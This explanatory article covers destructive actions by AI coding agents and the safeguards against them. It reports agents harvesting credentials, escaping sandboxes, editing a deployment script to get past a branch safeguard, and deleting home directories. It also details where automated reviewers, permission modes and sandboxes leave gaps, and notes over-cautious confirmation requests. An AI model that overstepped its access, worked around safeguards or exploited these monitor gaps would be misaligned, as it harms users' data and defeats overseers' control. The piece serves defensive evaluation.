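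| Model | Destructive actions, no policy | Destructive actions, with policy | All unintended outcomes, no policy | All unintended outcomes, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

For destructive actions, adding the policy alone worked as well as moving to Astra. For unintended outcomes as a whole, which also include unauthorized purchases and leaked data, moving to Astra helped more. These weren't coding tasks, and Astra differs from Sol in many ways besides its training on unauthorized actions. Sol's good result also depended on OpenAI having already trained it to follow such policies. Even so, a vendor that saw only the first two columns might reasonably decide that rewriting the instructions was enough.

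### Overreach in Anthropic's models

Anthropic has described similar overreach in its own models. According to *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the company's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, the model searched a computer's data on running programs for credentials and sometimes obtained them. In another incident, it escaped a secured sandbox.

A model destroys nothing by picking up a stray password, but the password may give it access to a production database, where a careless command can do far more damage than inside the project folder.

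According to the same summary, the most severe incidents all came before the final model's most effective training. This timing is weak evidence that training reduced the overreach, because other things may also have changed between the early versions and the final one.

Anthropic's view of the remaining failures resembles OpenAI's. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 overstepped in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and that the model did so to complete the user's task rather than to pursue a separate goal. During outside testing, a partner also saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity.

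### Delay, side effects and the failures that remain

Retraining is slower than changing the harness, but the gap is smaller than it used to be. From GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI published seven system cards for the main models discussed here, between 28 and 77 days apart. A fix for a failure discovered just after one release could therefore ship with the next, one to two and a half months later, if OpenAI can collect examples, train on them and test the result in that time. For comparison, Replit's harness changes took three days for separate databases and 49 for a planning-only mode. Users who stay on an older model don't get the improvement from retraining.

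OpenAI used to train a single fixed policy into its models for when to ask for confirmation while operating a user's computer. It trained GPT-5.4 instead to follow whatever confirmation policy appears in the model's instructions. The first benefit OpenAI lists is that it can update the policy quickly if it finds a problem. The change doesn't seem to have made the model less reliable. GPT-5.4 matched GPT-5.2 on all three of OpenAI's confirmation tests, with perfect scores for financial transactions and high-stakes messages and 0.94 for everything else. OpenAI still has to train the model to obey the policy it is given, but it doesn't have to repeat that training each time it changes the policy.

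A retrained model can also become too cautious. One that asks about every unfamiliar line in a file will rarely overwrite anything, but its users will soon stop reading the questions. OpenAI tracks unnecessary requests for confirmation as a separate fault. It also presented GPT-5.6's training as a way to keep overwriting rare "while improving autonomy," which suggests that the cautious prompting had limited its models' autonomy.

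Other side effects are harder to foresee. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks taken from OpenAI's staff, Astra drew fewer warnings overall than GPT-5.6 Sol but more for searching for credentials. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals misbehavior less often than that of earlier models, which leaves a system that monitors the reasoning with less evidence. The company is still investigating why and doesn't attribute the change to the training against unauthorized actions. Even so, anyone who switches to Astra for its better behavior also gets the less revealing reasoning.

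Training can't guarantee what a model will do in a particular case. Astra's score of 0.0% for destructive actions doesn't establish that its true rate is zero. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches roughly 3/*n*. A model with no failures in 1,000 runs could therefore still have a true rate of about 3 in 1,000, which would mean about 3,000 destructive actions over a million similar tasks. OpenAI also cautions that the absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

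In the simulation of staff tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs, or 0.063%, for behavior that a reasonable user would strongly object to, a category that includes deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs. In one of Astra's flagged runs, the user wanted emergency changes deployed directly from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed deployments only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception and then tried to deploy.

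## Planning-only modes, approval prompts and automated reviewers

A planning-only mode would have let Astra propose its exception to the deployment script before making the change. The user could then have accepted the exception, refused it or asked for another way to deploy. Replit, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all offer such a mode now, though some enforce it more strictly than others.

### What the agent can't do while planning

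Replit's agent can only discuss and plan until the user switches it back to building.

Gemini CLI enforces the read-only limit on planning in its harness. According to *Plan Mode*, a page of its documentation, a policy engine decides which tools the agent may use, and a built-in rule file keeps the project read-only during planning. The harness refuses any tool call that the rules forbid. Users can loosen the rules, for instance to allow Git commands that only report on the project. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* explains that the agent can also stop to ask the user a question. When the plan is ready, the user switches to a mode that allows edits.

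In planning mode, Codex can read files, search the code and ask questions. It doesn't edit files or run commands that change anything until the user approves the plan, according to *Planning Mode in Practice* (2026). Cunningham's *Plan mode*, a note on a change to Codex's code, describes the last step, when Codex displays the plan with the prompt "Implement this plan?"

Claude Code's plan mode seems to have become stricter. *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (December 2025), a programmer's investigation, found that the file-editing tools were still available during planning and that the model used one of them to write the plan. A short set of instructions in the prompt, with regular reminders that the project was read-only, kept the model from editing the source code. The programmer found no other enforcement, but usually ran Claude Code in full-access mode, which may have hidden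 some permission checks.

Anthropic now documents a firmer limit, under which Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves the plan. Shell commands are harder to restrict because the agent needs some of them to explore the project. If auto mode is available, its automated reviewer checks these commands. Otherwise, Claude Code asks the user about any command outside a built-in list of read-only ones. None of these limits apply in a terminal session where the user has made bypass permissions available. There, the model is still instructed only to plan, but any edit it attempts goes through.

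The protection of a planning-only mode ends when the user accepts the plan. Claude Code's first option is to approve the plan and continue in auto mode, or in bypass permissions mode if the user started the session with that enabled. A more cautious user can choose to approve each edit or send the plan back with comments.

The plan is only text and doesn't commit the agent to particular commands. In the web shop example, a plan to "remove folders the project no longer uses" sounds sensible, and a developer could easily accept it without realizing that the agent counts `uploads` among them. Whether the photographs were safe would then depend on the permission mode the developer chose next.

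### A code freeze in the chat

Nothing in Replit's harness enforced Jason Lemkin's code freeze. Claude Code now enforces such instructions somewhat better, at least in auto mode. If the user writes "don't push," the reviewer treats the message as a reason to block a push, even one it would normally allow, until the user lifts the restriction. The model can't lift it by deciding that the user's conditions have been met. But Claude Code doesn't save the restriction as a rule. The reviewer finds it by rereading the conversation, and the message may be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to free up space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for users who need a guarantee.

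Auto mode also approves edits to files in the working folder without sending them to the reviewer, a gap that matters more for a freeze like Lemkin's. If a user forbade all changes, the reviewer would enforce this only for actions such as shell commands, and ordinary edits would be prevented only if the model followed the instruction. A safer way to keep the project unchanged is to leave the agent in planning-only mode, with bypass permissions unavailable, or to remove its write permission.

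### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

At first, Claude Code could read files freely but needed the user's approval to write files, run shell commands or use the network. The users were mostly programmers, who could be expected to understand a command like `rm -rf`, but Anthropic says approval fatigue still appeared within weeks.

Users approved about 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's spring 2026 figures and 97% in August, when the company published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A better model proposes fewer bad commands, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that users were paying less attention. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who judges every prompt correctly will approve 99.9% of them.

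The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Users often reject a plan only because they want a different design, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 3% of permission prompts they rejected. Still, it suggests that people read plans. Anthropic estimates that permission prompts require a developer to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, and many of them concern commands the developer has no opinion about. Plans appear far less often and concern something the developer cares about.

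Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue than their approvals. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic found that 5% of these rules allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can do nearly anything a shell can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass permissions mode. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff allowed every command beginning with `python`, and that one configuration file always let Codex start another copy of itself in full-access mode.

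Prompts can therefore fail even for dangers that users would recognize, because many users have set the agent to approve actions automatically. Some of these users still supervise it. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Interrupting only helps if the user notices trouble in time, and `rm -rf` can finish before the user can stop it.

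A vendor can reduce the number of approval prompts with a sandbox, which cut them by 84% at Anthropic, or with finer permission modes. Claude Code's accept-edits mode lets the agent edit files and run common file commands, including `rm`, in the working folder without approval. The stricter `dontAsk` mode blocks anything that would have needed approval, which suits automated jobs where nobody is there to answer. For other uses, Anthropic and OpenAI both built an automated reviewer.

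### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sends only some actions to its reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which the agent can read and search without review. It can also edit files inside the project without review, on the theory that the user can check those edits later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier unless one of the user's narrower rules already allows them. While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends very broad rules, such as those that allow any Python command.

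The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for instance by stating that the user had implicitly approved something. It also removes tool output, since an attacker could have planted instructions in a web page or file. In Anthropic's tests, adding this material back made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions.

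In the web shop, the classifier would receive the request to delete whatever the project no longer needs and the command `rm -rf uploads`, but not the folder listing that showed customers' photographs. It would have to base any block on the fact that the developer never named `uploads`. Its instructions support this, because they treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them.

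Anthropic has since made an exception to the rule about tool output. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, such as `git reset --hard`, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and shows the classifier whether there is any work to lose.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model is told to block if in doubt and gives a one-word answer. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real overeager actions.

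| | False alarms on 10,000 tool calls | Misses on 52 overeager actions |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage makes the classifier miss more destructive commands, but the trade is worthwhile because those commands are so rare. At the invented rate from the expected-loss example, ten destructive commands in a million, the first stage alone would stop about nine of them and block 85,000 harmless commands. With both stages, the classifier would stop about eight and block 4,000 harmless ones. Few people would accept 81,000 more interruptions to catch one more destructive command.

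Even with both stages, harmless commands would make up nearly all the blocks in this example, so what happens after a block matters. Claude Code gives the model the reason and tells it to find a safer approach without trying to bypass the block. After a false alarm, the model usually needs one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an unattended run, nobody can answer, so the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with the rest.

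The 17% figure is rough because it corresponds to about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore excluded overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might have asked the agent to clean up a pull request, which is a set of proposed code changes. The classifier would treat this as permission for a force-push, although the user had said nothing about replacing the history on the server. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

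Anthropic acknowledged at the time that auto mode was a large improvement for people who had been bypassing permissions, but arguably a step backward for anyone who actually read every prompt.

### Auto-review at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally runs commands in a sandbox, where they need no approval. When the model tries to do something outside the sandbox, such as using the network or writing to another folder, Codex asks the user for approval. With Auto-review on, a second Codex agent decides whether to approve the action instead.

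*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) breaks down 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without the reviewer, Codex would have interrupted someone for all 720 actions. OpenAI estimates that Codex generally stops for a human about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval.

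The reviewer approves about 99% of requests, a higher rate than that of Claude Code's users, who are said to suffer from approval fatigue. OpenAI presents this as a sign that the tool is usable, but the reviewer's quality depends on how it handles dangerous requests. It denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeagerness, which included irreversible operations. It also denied 99.3% of synthetic attacks that tried to run hostile code or steal data, but the rate fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says the reviewer let most of those cases through because they weren't serious enough. Its researchers often agreed, though users who lost the files might not have.

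OpenAI says it uses a second agent because training pushes the main agent to complete its task, so the main agent may treat a request for approval as another obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether the action should run. Like Anthropic's classifier, it doesn't receive the main agent's hidden reasoning, but it does receive relevant tool output, which Anthropic's classifier does not. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer can also run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does.

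Such a reviewer could have looked inside `uploads` before deciding, but Codex would never have sent it the command, because the folder is inside the project and the sandbox lets commands change the project. Claude Code's auto mode does send `rm -rf uploads` to its classifier. But it doesn't send the edits the model makes to project files with its editing tool, so the model could overwrite something valuable without review.

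When the reviewer denies a request, Codex tells the main agent not to pursue the same result by a workaround. It ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can override a denial for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may deny it.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Before making auto mode the default for most subscribers in August 2026, Anthropic compared its responses to dangerous commands with people's. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it was measuring. They worked in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the organizers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command didn't run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic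 then gave the same commands to auto mode.

The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands the testers and auto mode disagreed on, so readers can calculate the rest of the table.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Having a person check every command that auto mode allowed would have stopped only six more. The testers blocked 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of the rest. This suggests that people and the classifier tend to miss the same things, which would make human review a weaker backstop.

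The study also contains the most direct evidence of approval fatigue. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change. But testers missed about five out of six even early in a session, so fatigue explains only part of the result.

Some of it may come from the setting. The testers weren't working on their own code and may reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment could hurt them. A developer with a production database open has more reason to be careful. The study's choice of commands also favored auto mode. A clearly dangerous command inserted into an unrelated task is the easiest kind for a classifier to catch, because nothing in the user's request could justify it. The user's request usually provides a partial excuse for real overeager actions.

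Anthropic's figures from actual use point in the same direction but show a smaller gap. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, at about the level of deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. People chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and flagged sessions aren't typical of all sessions. Still, differences of this kind are unlikely to hide a large advantage for manual approval.

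### An 81% miss rate

The first independent test of auto mode gave a much worse result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that made the goal clear but not the exact target or scope. The tasks were deleting old branches, canceling jobs, restarting services and clearing out files left by earlier work. The agent made 253 changes. According to Machine Heart's summary, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 142 of the changes went beyond what the user had authorized. Auto mode stopped 27 of those and let 115 through, a miss rate of 81%.

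Over a third of the agent's changes never reached the classifier because they were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review. These edits made up 51 of the 115 misses (calculated from the published rates), so even a perfect classifier would have missed 36% of the unauthorized changes.

The classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorized actions it reviewed and 32% of the authorized ones, so on this evidence it couldn't distinguish between them.

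*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, helps explain why. The researchers ran the same 128 tasks in November on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Alibaba's Qwen Code. All three reviewers still missed most of the unauthorized actions. But 132 of the 143 actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete stale files from a range of experiments. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, a limit the user hadn't mentioned.

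The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could touch, and gave the reviewers the same actions again.

| Test | Dangerous or unauthorized actions | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Anthropic, auto mode | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| OpenAI, Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 10% |
| Ji and colleagues, auto mode | 142 actions after ambiguous requests | 81% |
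| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code | 24 actions after ambiguous requests | 54% |
| Yang and colleagues, Codex | 84 actions after ambiguous requests | 93% |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code with the scope stated | The same 24 actions | 8% |
| Yang and colleagues, Codex with the scope stated | The same 84 actions | 20–26% |

Miss rates were low when the action was recognizably wrong and high when the reviewer had to guess what the user would have wanted. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81% miss rate and Anthropic's 17% to the different workloads, and don't regard the two figures as contradictory.

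However, the high figures are at least partly fair. Anthropic instructs its classifier not to treat a vague request as authorization for a destructive step, so the classifier should have blocked these actions even without knowing the missing rule. People also often give vague instructions, and the company's own list of past incidents includes an agent that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction.

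The expected loss depends heavily on the choice of test. If ten destructive commands would each cause $10,000 of damage and 80% of the damage can be recovered, a reviewer that catches 89% of the commands leaves a loss of $2,200. A reviewer that catches 19% leaves $16,200, slightly less than the $17,280 left by the human testers. A typical user's commands probably include both obvious and ambiguous cases, but nobody has published the proportions.

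Stating the scope also reduced false alarms on authorized actions, from 42% to 2% for Claude Code. When the researchers reran the complete tasks with the scope stated in an extra sentence, none of the three agents proposed an unauthorized action in 384 attempts. But the researchers took these sentences from the answer key and didn't test incomplete or mistaken ones. A developer in a hurry may not think to specify whose files the agent can delete.

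Switching to a stronger reviewer model was less useful. It didn't reduce the misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, it reduced them from ten to one out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer whenever Claude Code prompted it to reason about an action. Claude Code blocks any action for which it gets no answer. On another set of tasks, the same change raised the number of authorized actions blocked from 23 to 134 out of 224.

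Claude Code's classifier still can't always identify what a command refers to. For example, a command that cancels a job by its number doesn't show whose job it is, and Claude Code removes the tool output containing that information from the classifier's input. Codex's reviewer sometimes correctly judged that the user hadn't authorized an action but approved it anyway because the likely damage seemed limited. In one run, it approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorized and medium risk.

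### Effects that a command doesn't show

A reviewer that reads only the command can miss damage even when the user's request is clear. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which programmers run to remove files they can rebuild. The command follows instructions in a file called the Makefile, so in a badly written project the same command might also delete the source code and its history.

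The researchers built a reviewer called Caper that runs the command in a saved copy of the environment and reports which files changed and what else the command tried to do. It then uses a model to check whether those effects fit the user's task. If the check fails, Caper restores the saved copy. On 102 tasks where the harm was inside a tool that the agent had to run, Caper let the damage through in 7.8%, compared with 35% to 94% for six existing systems. It blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions of the same tasks.

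One of the six systems was Claude Code's auto mode with an OpenAI model in place of Anthropic's classifier, so the test doesn't measure the product Anthropic ships. Caper also can't undo anything sent outside the computer, so it blocks outside network access. For ordinary files, running the command on a copy seems clearly better than having a model predict its effects.

### The deletions of August and September 2026

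Two large deletions by Claude Code made the news soon after auto mode became the default. It would be useful to know whether the reviewer approved them or the users had turned it off.

The developer Sebastien Guillemot reported the first on August 26. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, agents kept leaving junk in his folder for temporary files, so he asked Claude Fable for a script that would give each agent its own folder there and clean it up afterwards. Fable started a second copy of itself to look for flaws in the script. Anthropic's harness flagged the script as risky and downgraded the model, first to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8, which ran a test of the deletion safeguard. The test erased 700 GB, including a week of work. In a post that Campbell (2026) shared, Guillemot wrote that the sandbox "didn't work."

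The automatic downgrade may have contributed, as the headline suggests. If so, it would be an odd case of a safety measure in the harness making things worse by changing the model. But nobody knows what Fable would have done in the same position, and Guillemot blamed Fable in the post.

It is unclear which permission mode was on. Auto mode had been the default on individual plans for 12 days, but people who had already chosen another mode kept it. In Anthropic's June figures, a quarter of sessions started with permissions bypassed. Whether in auto mode or with permissions bypassed, Claude Code should ask before running a command that it recognizes as deleting the home directory. Anthropic warns that this check can miss some commands and also recommends a sandbox enforced by the operating system. The sandbox in Guillemot's test was instead a script that Claude had just written.

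In a similar case, Claude Opus 5 mistook another developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it, according to Tom's Hardware (*Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*).

The September case comes from a Reddit post that its author later deleted. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports the developer's claim that Claude Code removed 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The permission mode is unclear here too, so neither case is evidence for or against auto mode.

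In *When an AI agent gets filesystem access*, the anonymous blogger claudenews (2026) connects the September deletion with Windows junctions, links that make one folder appear inside another. On this account, Claude Code was deleting a test environment and followed the junctions into the live files. The blog is a weak source, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, the command may have named only the test folder, giving a user or classifier little reason to object.

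## Sandboxes and separate databases

To stop the September deletion, a user or reviewer would have had to recognize beforehand that the command would reach the live files. A sandbox doesn't require this, because the operating system checks each write or deletion when a program attempts it and blocks any outside the permitted folders.

A sandbox could therefore have saved the September files if they were outside the project folder, but probably not on that computer. It appears to have run Windows, since the junctions suspected of causing the loss are a Windows feature. Anthropic says Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox on Windows unless the developer uses it in WSL2, a Linux system inside Windows.

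### How the operating system enforces the limits

A program can delete a file only through the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sandbox gives the kernel a set of limits to enforce on one command. Suppose the agent in the web shop runs the project's build script, and a mistake in the script points its cleanup step at the home directory instead of `build`.

1. The harness starts the script in the sandbox, which permits changes only in `shop` and a temporary folder.
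2. The script starts a second program to clear out old files. This *child process* inherits the limits, as does anything it starts in turn.
3. The second program asks the kernel to delete a file elsewhere in the home directory. The kernel refuses and returns an error such as "Operation not permitted."
4. The harness adds the error to the prompt, and the model can correct the script or ask the user for help.

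A permission rule would have checked only the command the model proposed, which was an innocent request to build the project.

On a Mac, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI can all use Seatbelt, a macOS feature that limits what a program can access. On Linux, Claude Code and Codex both use bubblewrap, which gives a command its own restricted view of the disk. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) shows how Codex uses bubblewrap to make the whole disk read-only for the command, then makes the working folder writable. Codex also uses seccomp, which filters the requests a program can make to the kernel. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes an earlier version that limited file access with Landlock, a different Linux feature.

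Gemini CLI can also use a container, a packaged environment with its own file system. According to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, the container can access the user's project folder but not the rest of the disk. Codex and Gemini CLI also have sandboxes for Windows.

Blocking network access also helps prevent deletions. A command confined to `shop` can't touch the developer's other folders, but with network access it might delete a remote database or overwrite a shared Git history. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the network only through a *proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that passes traffic only to approved sites. The list of approved sites starts empty. Most database drivers, the components that programs use to connect to databases, ignore the proxy and so can't connect at all. That would prevent many accidental deletions of remote data, though a developer who works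 on a database will soon want an exception.

### What each agent's sandbox allows

The table gives the defaults in Anthropic's documentation from October 2026, OpenAI's from June and Google's from August. Codex cloud is the version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's computers instead of the user's. MCP servers are programs that give an agent extra tools, and hooks are scripts that the harness runs at set moments, such as after each edit.

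| | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Codex cloud | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On by default? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| What it can write | The working folder, folders the user adds and a temporary folder | The working folder and temporary folders | Its own container | The project folder |
| What it can read | Nearly the whole computer | The whole disk | Its own container | On a Mac, most files; in a container, the project folder |
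| Network access | Each new site needs approval | Off | On during setup, off while the agent works | Open on a Mac |
| What runs outside | Built-in file and web tools, MCP servers and hooks | Web search and connected apps | The setup step, which finishes before the agent starts | Nothing, since the whole program runs inside |

The Codex entries come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, apart from Vaughan's account of what Codex CLI can read. Codex also checks whether the folder is under version control. If it is, Codex recommends letting the agent write there. Otherwise it recommends read-only access, which is sensible because a deleted file would have no saved history.

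Google's documentation describes a second option, "tool sandboxing," which confines individual tools instead of the whole program. It explains how to turn this off but not whether it is on by default. Google ended access to Gemini CLI on June 18 for free users and individual subscribers, while business customers and people with paid API keys kept it, according to *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* (2026). Antigravity has a sandbox for terminal commands, but Google's documentation, as the blogger DeepakNess quoted it, described it as off by default and available only on macOS. Google warned that this might change.

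By default, Codex runs commands in a sandbox and doesn't review the ones that run inside it, while Claude Code has its reviewer on and its sandbox off. In the web shop, Codex's defaults would protect everything outside `shop` from `rm -rf ~` but would allow `rm -rf uploads`. Claude Code's defaults should stop both commands, but only if the reviewer detects the danger, which it sometimes fails to do. Codex's default seems safer against a catastrophic mistake such as deleting a home directory.

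### What the 84% figure measures

When Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025, it reported that the sandbox had reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The announcement doesn't give the number of developers, the period covered or the number of prompts before the change. Anthropic's engineers may also have been better than most customers at adapting the sandbox to their work.

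The 84% reduction is in permission prompts, and most of it follows directly from the design, because in the sandbox's auto-allow mode Claude Code stops asking about nearly all commands that run inside. Suppose a developer used to see 100 prompts a day and now sees 16. The developer is better off if the other 84 were for harmless builds and tests, but the reduction would be the same if one of them was for `rm -rf uploads` and the command deleted the photographs. Anthropic hasn't published a comparison of how much data users lose with and without the sandbox.

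Developers may pay more attention to the remaining prompts. Testers in Anthropic's later study did worst after 50 or more prompts, and a developer who sees 16 a day would never reach that point. But even fresh testers approved most of the dangerous commands, so the sandbox has to prevent most of the damage.

### Less supervision inside a firm boundary

Anthropic gives the main argument for sandboxes: "A tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight." Supervision has to work for every command, including those that arrive when the reviewer is tired. A boundary limits the damage even when nobody is watching, if it is set up correctly.

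The expected-loss formula shows when the exchange is worthwhile. In the original example, approval and review caught half of the destructive commands, leaving a loss of $10,000 per million commands. If the user stops supervising, the loss doubles to $20,000. But if a sandbox also cuts the average damage per destructive command from $10,000 to $2,000, the loss falls to $4,000. With these numbers, any boundary that cuts the damage by more than half more than makes up for the lack of supervision.

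The calculation depends on the boundary covering everything the agent does, but Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Anthropic therefore considers it not enough for fully unattended work. For sessions in bypass permissions mode, the company recommends running all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox program, so that the file tools, MCP servers and hooks are also isolated.

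Bypass permissions mode also weakens the built-in sandbox. When the sandbox blocks a command, the model can request to rerun it outside the sandbox. In manual mode, the user decides whether to allow this. With permissions bypassed, the command reruns without a prompt, and Claude Code also allows connections to sites the user never approved. Users can turn off the reruns with the strict sandbox mode setting and lock the list of allowed sites with another setting.

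Anthropic set a firmer boundary for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, because someone organizing invoices can't be expected to judge the risk of a shell command. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can see only the folders the user has shared. The user can make each folder read-only, writable, or writable with deletion blocked. With deletion blocked, a mistaken `rm` would fail even inside the shared folder, though the agent could presumably still destroy a file's contents by overwriting them.

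### Two databases for every Replit app

Replit applies the same principle to data by separating the development and production databases. According to Replit, the agent can change the development database, used for building and testing, but not the production database, which holds the published app's live records. The agent can still read live data through a *read replica*, a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. With this separation, the commands that deleted Jason Lemkin's records of executives and companies would have damaged only the development data.

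Some changes do have to reach production. If the agent adds discounts to the web shop, for example, the live database needs a new column to store them.

1. The agent adds the column to the development database and writes the code that uses it.
2. When the user publishes the new version, Replit compares the structure of the two databases and works out which changes production needs.
3. Replit flags any change that could remove data. It also offers a temporary copy of production where the user can test the new version.
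4. The user approves the changes, and Replit applies them to the production database. The test records stay in the development database.

The protection is strongest for rows, the individual records. If the agent deletes every customer record from the development database, the records in production are unaffected. But if it deletes the column that holds customer addresses, publishing will delete that column from production too, unless the user heeds the warning.

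Renaming a column can also delete data, though less obviously. If the agent changes `price` to `unit_price`, Replit asks the user to confirm that this is a rename, and without that confirmation it drops the old column and every price in it. Approval fatigue should be a smaller problem here because publishing happens far less often than running a command, but someone who built the shop by describing it in English may not understand the question.

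Users can also bypass the separation by accident, because it protects only the production database that Replit manages. If a user has added a connection to an outside database in Secrets, the panel where Replit stores passwords and connection details, the app may use that database instead. The agent's access then depends on the permissions that come with the connection. Replit also warns that an old connection left in Secrets can override the correct one.

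People can also damage production directly by turning on editing and changing live records by hand, or by running database commands in a console. Some users can copy the development data into production when they first publish, which is a mistake if that data includes invented customers.

Older apps got this protection late. According to Replit's *Create production database when publishing*, newer apps automatically get a production database when they need one, but people whose apps still use the company's previous database system have to create one themselves. Under that system, copying an app could leave the original, the copy, and the published versions of both connected to one database. Replit shut down these shared databases on June 8, 2026, almost 11 months after Lemkin lost his data.

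The agent sometimes confuses the two databases. In *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a post on a Replit forum, a customer complains of repeatedly explaining the arrangement to the agent. The agent eventually acknowledged that it had been writing to the development database and that the data wouldn't carry over to production. This is one person's report, and the agent's account of its own mistake may be unreliable. But if it is right, the separation limited the harm to some wasted work, when the confusion could have damaged live data.

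The app itself remains a danger, because once the user publishes the agent's code, that code can change the production database. If the agent wrote a faulty routine for removing inactive accounts, the published app could delete real customers even though the separation worked as designed. Testing the app on a copy of the production database might catch this, but only if the test runs the routine.

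### Damage inside the boundary

Files inside the project folder are exposed in a similar way. A developer who knows that `uploads` is irreplaceable can exclude it from the area the agent can write to. In Claude Code, a rule that forbids editing a folder applies to both the file tools and sandboxed commands. Such a rule only helps developers who anticipated the danger.

Codex automatically makes the `.git` folder, where Git keeps the project's history, read-only. If a sandboxed command deleted everything else in the project, the developer could still restore whatever they had committed. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to only a few items in that folder, so the same command could also destroy the local history. But Git has to write to the folder to make a commit, so Codex has to leave the sandbox for ordinary commits.

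The writable area also depends on where the user starts the agent. Opening Claude Code in the home directory makes most of that directory writable, and the sandbox then does little to prevent the losses reported in late 2025.

### Valid credentials

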